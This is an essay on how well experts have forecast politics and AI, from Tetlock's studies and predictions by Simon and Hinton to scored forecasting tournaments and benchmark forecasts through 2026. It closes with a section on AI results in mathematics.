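The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts in the 1980s, after watching political advisers on the left and right explain away their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 experts, who included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, typically had a doctorate and twelve years' experience. Jason Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that for each question the experts divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government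 losing, keeping or strengthening its position.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions, while *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) gives 82,361. The larger figure probably counts the three probabilities in each answer separately, since a third of it is about 27,500, close to the smaller one.

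Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. The scores below come from Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*. Higher scores are better, and the average expert scores zero.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Frequencies from the recent past, broad version | −0.045 |
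| Experts with one big idea | −0.025 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | −0.01 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Experts with many ideas | 0.015 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.035 |
| Formal statistical models | 0.07 |

Simply continuing each case's own trend beat the experts, though not every simple rule did. The best human forecasters could explain only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the formal models explained 47% on average.

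In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common penalty for probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Saying 90% about events that happen 70% of the time gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as saying 50% every time. Saying 70% gives 0.21. By this measure, the experts' overconfidence cancelled the whole benefit of knowing which outcome was more likely.

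Tetlock called people with one big idea hedgehogs and those with many ideas foxes. Hedgehogs applied a single theory to many subjects and often called events certain or impossible. Foxes drew on varied sources and often said "however". Hedgehogs did worse in their own field than outside it. When events surprised them, they changed their minds by only 19% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 59% for foxes. But the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and it beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. Many of their errors went in opposite directions and cancelled out, which would not have happened if they had all leaned the same way.

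Tetlock found that better-known experts tended to predict less accurately. The correlation was mild, so it gives little reason to dismiss any particular famous expert, but it was the strongest he found between accuracy and an expert's background or standing. Years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference. The experts did far better than a comparison group of Berkeley undergraduates, however, so not everyone's opinion is as good as an expert's.

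### How far the study applies to AI

Some of Tetlock's findings may not carry over to AI. His experts answered a long list of questions anonymously and gained nothing by being accurate, so many of their answers may have been hasty. Tetlock and colleagues later ran forecasting teams in a scored public competition. Their forecasters showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters, who are among the best-calibrated professionals. Overconfidence is therefore not a fixed trait of people who make predictions.

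The success of simple rules is also harder to apply to AI. Governments and borders usually stay the same for a few years, so a forecast of no change is hard to beat. In AI, continuing the trend means predicting large changes, and the prediction depends on which trend the forecaster picks. Someone who learned from Tetlock only that dramatic forecasts are usually wrong would have predicted AI badly in recent years.

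The finding about fame may also apply less strongly to AI researchers. Political commentators often become famous because television producers like confident guests, whereas leading AI researchers usually became famous for discoveries. Their fame is better evidence of technical ability, though it may still lead them to speak on subjects where they have no special skill.

### Herbert Simon, 1957 to 1965

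Herbert Simon had already helped write a program that proved theorems in logic when he spoke to the Operations Research Society of America in 1957, the year after the Dartmouth workshop. He said the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create" (Open Philanthropy, 2016). In the version of the talk they published in 1958, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", if the rules allowed it to compete, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. They also made ten-year predictions about music and psychology.

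Conversable Economist (2020) reprints Simon's evidence for his forecast. One computer designed small electric motors, one played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. Another composed music, which Simon called aesthetically interesting on the word of "a competent judge", so part of his forecast relied on someone else's authority. He based the ten-year limit on the speed of research.

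Simon's chess and theorem predictions both failed. According to AGIRecord, a website that collects failed AI predictions, the best chess programs of 1968 were well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, forty years after the talk. These failures alone are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seem. Simon gave no probabilities, and even if he had meant 90% for each of four independent predictions, two or more would have failed about 5% of the time. All four also assumed that research would stay fast, which made them more likely to fail together. The size of the error is stronger evidence, since chess took four times as long as he had allowed.

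In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", but no machine had come close by 1985.

Simon's technical insight was that a program could solve hard problems by using rules of thumb to search through possible steps. That works when the rules are fixed and the program can check whether it has succeeded, as in chess or logic. But "any work a man can do" also covers nursing, plumbing and looking after children. To predict when machines would do those jobs, Simon needed to know what perception, dexterity and everyday knowledge the jobs require, and he had learned little about that from working on logic and chess.

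### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton is one of the main creators of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" and that it was "completely obvious" deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He then qualified the timing but not the outcome: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already," as quoted in The New Republic. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, found the argument compelling and recalls that neither of the two other leading AI researchers on stage objected.

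The ten years ended in November 2026. According to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% over roughly that period. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job postings for radiologists, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. These figures show that stopping training in 2016 would have made a serious shortage worse. AI may still have saved labour, because an ageing population and wider health insurance also raised demand.

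Hinton's expertise covered the claim that software would learn to read medical images well. His advice also depended on three claims about medicine, law and economics: that reading images was most of a radiologist's job, that hospitals and insurers would accept a reading without a doctor, and that the number of scans would not grow enough to use up the time saved. If each of the four claims had been 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would have been only 41%.

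Most of the error in Hinton's prediction came from the three claims outside his field. Gans cites an estimate that diagnosis takes only about a third of radiologists' time. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made imaging cheaper and faster. If AI had halved the time spent on diagnosis, each case would have taken five-sixths as long, but with 25% more cases, radiologists would still have had about 4% more work.

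In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. The narrower claim is much closer to his expertise and has held up better, although most radiology models in 2025 still detected only a single finding in one type of image. But it can't support his advice about how many people should enter the profession. Medical students listened to that advice, and a trainee radiologist wrote in The New Republic of knowing at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

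People remember these forecasts because eminent experts got them wrong, so they aren't evidence of how often eminent experts are wrong. Hinton had also been right about something much larger when he kept working on neural networks for decades while most of his field doubted them. In his 2007 talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock credits hedgehogs with some of the most far-sighted successes, but says they also have many far-fetched failures. Experts sometimes expect too little of AI, too. In January 2026, for example, Planned Obsolescence (2026) made a forecast about the software tasks AI could complete, and by early March it already looked clearly too cautious.

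### Carlini's survey of 90% ranges

Overconfidence is sometimes visible before anyone knows the answers. In November 2024, Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who studies the security of AI systems, asked readers of *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) roughly 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Half asked for the probability of an event, and the others asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer.

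One question asked what share of the participants in a well-known programming contest the best AI system would beat. Readers could have guaranteed being right by answering 0% to 100%, but most gave narrow ranges, and these overlapped so little that no value fell within more than half of them. At least half the readers would therefore be wrong whatever the result, when only about a tenth should be, so bad luck with a surprising result can't explain the errors.

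Carlini (2025) reported that readers were overconfident on every question. They were almost certain that transformers, the design behind today's language models, would still dominate in 2027, and highly confident that they would not in 2030. Some readers were also out of date, expecting the best AI system of 2027 to beat less than half of the contestants, a level Carlini thought an existing model could probably already reach.

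The respondents were readers of Carlini's website, who may have known more about AI than most people but were not a sample of experts. The survey shows that many of their ranges were too narrow. Carlini hoped to start settling questions in 2026, but the site appears to have no scores yet, so the survey can't show whether readers expected too much or too little of AI.

### Why experts become too sure

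Experts who never learn whether their predictions were right can't learn how wide their ranges should be. Even practice may help only with the subject they practiced on. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock says researchers disagree about how much calibration training in one field helps in another.

Experts can also explain feedback away. When their predictions failed, Tetlock's experts often said that the event had almost happened or would happen eventually. Hinton's comment that he was wrong only about timing resembles the second defence. He may be right, but a forecast with a date is partly about timing, and someone who can always move the date never has to become less confident. Jason Collins points out that experts who wanted credit for their own near misses almost never gave it to their opponents.

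Audiences reward confidence. Tetlock describes a television producer choosing an expert who is sure that Saudi Arabia will have a coup over one who explains why it probably won't. Tschoegl, who used to forecast the Japanese economy for a bank, found that clients ignored a forecaster who presented a scenario as unlikely but worth considering. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe may likewise be ignored unless they sound surer, although a 5% risk deserves attention. Even if every expert were honest, audiences would hear too much certainty, because the most certain experts would get the most invitations.

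Experts also forget that their whole view of a subject may be wrong. Tetlock found that they nearly always worked out the odds as if their own understanding were correct. The full calculation is

P(event) = P(event | view right) × P(view right) + P(event | view wrong) × P(view wrong)

Suppose a researcher has a theory of AI progress under which a certain breakthrough has a 95% chance of happening by 2030. The researcher is 75% sure of the theory and would put the chance at 30% if it were wrong. The overall probability is 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25, or about 79%. A researcher who announces 95% has left out the chance that the theory is wrong.

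Imagining more possibilities does not reliably fix overconfidence. When Tetlock asked experts to consider many detailed ways Canada might break up or hold together, their probabilities added up to 1.58 on average instead of 1. The foxes did worst, with a total of 2.09. Each story seemed plausible by itself, and correcting the totals afterwards left the foxes no more accurate than the hedgehogs. A long list of ways AI could cause a disaster, or people could prevent one, may similarly make each seem too likely.

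### When a forecast is really advocacy

Some confident statements may not be forecasts. Harford (2026) points out in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that people often make predictions to influence the future as well as to describe it. Simon was urging operations researchers to take up a new way of solving problems, and Hinton was telling medical schools what to do. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs defended their records by saying that they had made "the right mistake", arguing that it is better to be safe than sorry. Warning of an unlikely disaster can be reasonable even if the disaster never happens.

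If this is true of a statement, listeners should not treat its confidence as a probability. An advocate who would sound equally sure whether they thought the outcome 20% or 90% likely tells listeners very little about which they believe. The defence therefore protects the speaker's reputation for calibration but makes the statement much weaker evidence. It also fits Hinton's case poorly, since he called the outcome obvious and later said he had been wrong about the timing, not that he had deliberately exaggerated.

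Advocacy can't explain most of the measured overconfidence either. Tetlock adjusted his scoring to allow for experts who preferred one kind of mistake to another, and the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes. His experts were also too sure even though they were anonymous, as Carlini's readers were by default, and so had little chance to persuade the public.

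## How expert forecasts of AI since 2022 compared with events

Nobody can yet score experts' predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, but many of their shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. Since 2022, researchers have asked hundreds of people to predict benchmark scores, company revenues and other measurable results by a fixed date. They can use the outcomes to compare the accuracy of experts' forecasts about AI with that of forecasts from superforecasters, the public and simple rules.

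### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts on 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about disasters as late as 2100. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants could not change their forecasts after 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

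By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 7.2% chance to the score that language models reached on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, while experts had given it 25%. For the score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages, superforecasters had given 20.1% and experts 43.5%. Across these two results and two in mathematics, the superforecasters' average was 9.7% and the experts' was 24.6%.

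On each of these questions, the experts gave a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, the product of these ratios, about 65, would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But benchmark scores tend to rise together, so the four results may amount to little more than one test, with a ratio of about 3.

Experts may also have forecast AI more accurately than superforecasters because they were more optimistic about technology in general. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts thus expected more progress than superforecasters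 in climate technology as well as AI, but their climate technology forecasts were less accurate.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most accurate of these groups beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Individual participants did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. Tetlock had found much the same for political trends. The choice of questions favored these rules, since many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

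Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest difference in accuracy between the groups. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. A median can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, such as underestimating AI progress.

The organisers also tested whether short-run accuracy could show whose views on long-run risk deserve trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A small correlation may still exist, because with 169 people one below about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from chance, and 38 questions measure skill only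 roughly, which makes any real link look weaker. But these results give no reason to favour either the participants who feared extinction from AI or those who did not.

### The AI Digest survey

The tournament's participants might have done better on AI if they had taken rapid progress more seriously. Most respondents to an AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 did take it seriously. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the forecasts of the survey's 421 respondents, most of whom had come through X or the AI Digest's newsletter. Although 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years of it. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, above 10%.

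The next table compares their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025. The last column shows the rise they expected divided by the actual rise.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected rise ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
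| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 is the level of a human expert. Respondents also came within a point of the right score on a fifth benchmark, in mathematics. Most of these forecasts were close, but the last column shows that even well-informed people misjudged the speed of progress on some tests by large factors. Some respondents started from an older SWE-bench score of 55%, and measured from there, they overestimated the rise by only 27%. On Cybench, some respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might draw attention to the danger of cyberattacks.

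Respondents did less well outside benchmarks. They forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers posed by its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts had an average Brier penalty of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, although three related events are too few to establish much. Many respondents had doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help in creating biological and similar threats, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 reached that level.

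Respondents' largest error was about revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Roughly two-fifths of the shortfall came from the starting figure they were shown, $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, and applying the same expected growth to that figure gives about $22 billion. The rest of the shortfall arose because respondents expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold and it grew almost 5-fold. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

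Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, predicted higher benchmark scores than those with later dates. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the slight advantage of those with later dates could be chance. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect a long wait for human-level AI. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, disagree about the wait partly because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poorer guide to progress towards human-level AI. At the time, Lifland gave a median date of around 2031 and Erdil had argued for a wait of several decades, and predicting next year's scores well would not establish either date.

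### What the expert panel expected

Respondents to the AI Digest survey volunteered, and few were senior. The Forecasting Research Institute instead recruited experts to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel for their standing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts of the kind policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The experts have answered monthly surveys since June 2025, as have superforecasters and members of the public. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

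In those surveys, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would assist with 18% of American work hours and use 7% of the country's electricity. The heads of leading AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average expert gave a 23% chance to the scenario closest to those predictions, and 28% to one in which progress largely stopped. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts, and the public expected less on most questions.

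Murphy and colleagues also measured how much of the uncertainty came from doubt within each expert's mind and how much from disagreement between experts. For a pooled forecast that gives every expert equal weight,

total variance = average variance of each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts

Each part made up about half of the total variance, so a listener who adopts a single expert's range of outcomes leaves out about half of the panel's uncertainty. To include it, they would have to make a typical range about 1.4 times as wide, because width grows with the square root of the variance.

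Some of the panel's forecasts soon proved too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

### How long a task AI can complete

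In spring 2026, the panel forecast a measure known as the time horizon. METR gives AI models software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to that human time t, which has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, and β measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β), so it is always shorter. For example, if β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours. Neither figure measures how long the model works, and models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

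When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already within the range of expert and superforecaster medians, with more than seven months left in the year.

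The experts' forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months, close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. At that pace, the time horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours by December. Benjamin Todd, who is on the panel, forecast 6 hours. The forecasts differed over whether the faster recent pace would last, which no one could tell from the trend alone.

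Forecasters with strong records also made this mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, made a forecast in January 2026 that soon looked too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that continuing the long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for faster progress, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 for the previous best model. METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate was weak evidence about the exact level.

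The measurements became less useful as models improved. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and by August METR had added no model newer than Mythos Preview. In November it published new evaluations with much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The 3.1 hours from May is therefore the last 80% figure directly comparable with the panel's forecast.

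Even that figure depends on how the time people take on each task is estimated. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

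In 2022, superforecasters expected much less of AI than experts did, but they later revised their views more than experts did. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average superforecaster's rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the average expert's from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap between them. The public's average rating barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

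### Todd's comparison of the groups

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that it would have been reasonable to expect what company leaders predicted for six months ahead to take six to 18 months.

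Todd's forecasts were also mostly too low. In August 2025, Todd expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro to reach 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of any group on the panel. By Todd's account, the score had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Of five formal forecasts that Todd reviewed, three were still within the stated range and two were far too low. One mistake was to assume a pace midway between the slower progress before 2024 and the faster progress since. Another was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as tiny, when on the usual curve of progress it is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

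AI companies' revenue grew faster than nearly everyone had forecast. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Todd had forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by December, and thought this might prove too high. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. An out-of-date starting value probably contributed to this error, as one did in the AI Digest's revenue forecasts. Murphy and colleagues had shown panellists a figure of 2% for late 2024, which later research revised to about 4.1%. The 4% forecast implied a doubling from 2%, but use grew only about 1.4-fold from the revised figure.

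One prominent forecast erred in the opposite direction, by predicting faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, progress that the scenario expected within a year would take about 18 months. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues also judged that by November, AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimate for Anthropic was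 right.

Todd ranks company leaders higher than their commercial interest in bold predictions would suggest. However, the ranking is based on one period of unusually fast progress, when people who always predict the most progress will look best. The same tendency made experts on climate technology do worse in the tournament. Todd's rule for company leaders also covers only short-term predictions. If the same proportion held for predictions two years ahead, the events would take two to six years, but nobody can check that yet.

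### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Most cases where experts underestimated AI involve tests whose answers a computer can check. AI companies can train models directly on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. People who predicted slow progress could therefore have been wrong about the benchmarks but more accurate about AI's other abilities.

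Models with excellent benchmark scores struggle with some ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities. METR's November evaluations included tasks that need judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, Newsroom America reported, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

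In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap. He converted scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons and estimated that the best model of 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Comparing each company's figure with the benchmark estimate for the same model reduces the ratios to 33 and 41.

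By Naam's estimate, the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours was about eight times too low for METR's tasks, but about 17 times longer than the work OpenAI's models could reliably do in-house. The estimate of 26.7 hours is well beyond what METR's tasks could measure well, so the exact ratios are unreliable. Part of the gap also arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, while a company's work depends on context that an outsider lacks. Naam lists a further objection from critics, that some of that work may be impossible for anyone. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain by measurement alone, and it supports forecasters who expected AI to achieve high scores well before it could reliably help with ordinary work.

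Customers paid far more for AI than even enthusiastic forecasters had expected, but spending on AI has not yet had a large effect on the wider economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected little effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and Todd judges that they were right. Because the groups of forecasters largely agreed on this prediction, its accuracy does not show which group to believe when they disagree.

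That success also needs qualification. Murphy and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2025 and found small effects on total employment but some signs of less entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI. They also cite the economist Jason Furman, who attributed roughly half of American economic growth in the first half of 2025 to the AI boom. Much of that growth came from spending on computers and software to build and run AI, rather than from the rest of the economy using AI to produce more.

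## How experts misjudged AI in mathematics

Almost nobody foresaw how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used a mathematical problem to show why some advances are so hard to predict. They thought people were quite good at predicting how long "grind", or steady work, would take, because they get feedback on similar projects. Video games, for example, come out roughly when their makers expect, though often late. Progress that needs a new insight is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem.

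Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged that the hypothesis's age was some evidence that a proof was not close. By 2012 it had been unsolved for 153 years. If 2012 was equally likely to fall at any point in the period the problem would remain unsolved, the chance of a proof within the next t years was t / (153 + t), or about 8% for 14 years. On 20 November 2026, 14 years later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Claude.

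### What AI solved in 2026

The proof came at the end of six months in which AI settled several famous problems.

| Date in 2026 | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture: how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart | OpenAI's model disproved it |
| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra dating from 1939 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample |
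| September | Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow | OpenAI solved it |
| 6 October | Unique Games Conjecture, about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to many hard problems | OpenAI proved it |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude proved it |

Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven. Williams (2026) also reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, and that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier-Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann proof.

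Mathematicians could check some of these results quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that they had verified the Jacobian result by the next morning. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several checking programs then accepted the proof, including two that come with a proof that they can't accept false proofs.

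### What forecasters had expected

In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of about this rank was 2054. If the chance of success were the same every year, that would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026.

In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2030. A quarter put the chance at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

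The question's rules partly explain these low figures. A problem counted as solved only when the Clay Institute said so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write up the panel's results, gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* records how pleased he was to find it. Because OpenAI released its Navier-Stokes solution in September 2026, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as false. The forecasters who gave the lowest probabilities will then get the best scores, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026.

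The rule also affects the figure for 2030, because a solution would have to appear by the end of 2028. An expert who saw a 40% chance of that, and a 50% chance that the institute would then accept the solution in time, would answer 20%. But many experts who gave low forecasts also expressed doubts about AI itself. Todd, who had given a 7% chance by December 2027, now calls that estimate "woefully off".

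Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were also doubtful. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) stood at 38% in November 2025. The other 62% covered both a solution by people without AI and no solution in time. A narrower question (Metaculus, 2024) required that an AI work independently and that the work be published in a journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

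FrontierMath, a benchmark made by Epoch AI, gives a cleaner comparison because it involves no prize committee. According to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?*, Epoch paid mathematicians up to $1,000 for each new problem and collected the problems over an encrypted messaging app to keep them out of AI training data. Scientific American reported that the best early models solved less than 2% of them. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, reviewed some of the problems in 2024. According to Ars Technica's *New secret math benchmark stumps AI models and PhDs alike* (2024), he thought the only way to solve them in the near term was to combine a person with some expertise, a modern AI and algebra software.

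By April 2025 an OpenAI model had solved 19% without such a partner. Murphy and colleagues gave the panel this figure, and the median expert then predicted 75% by the end of 2030. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. The median member of the public predicted 50%. According to Todd, the best score reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

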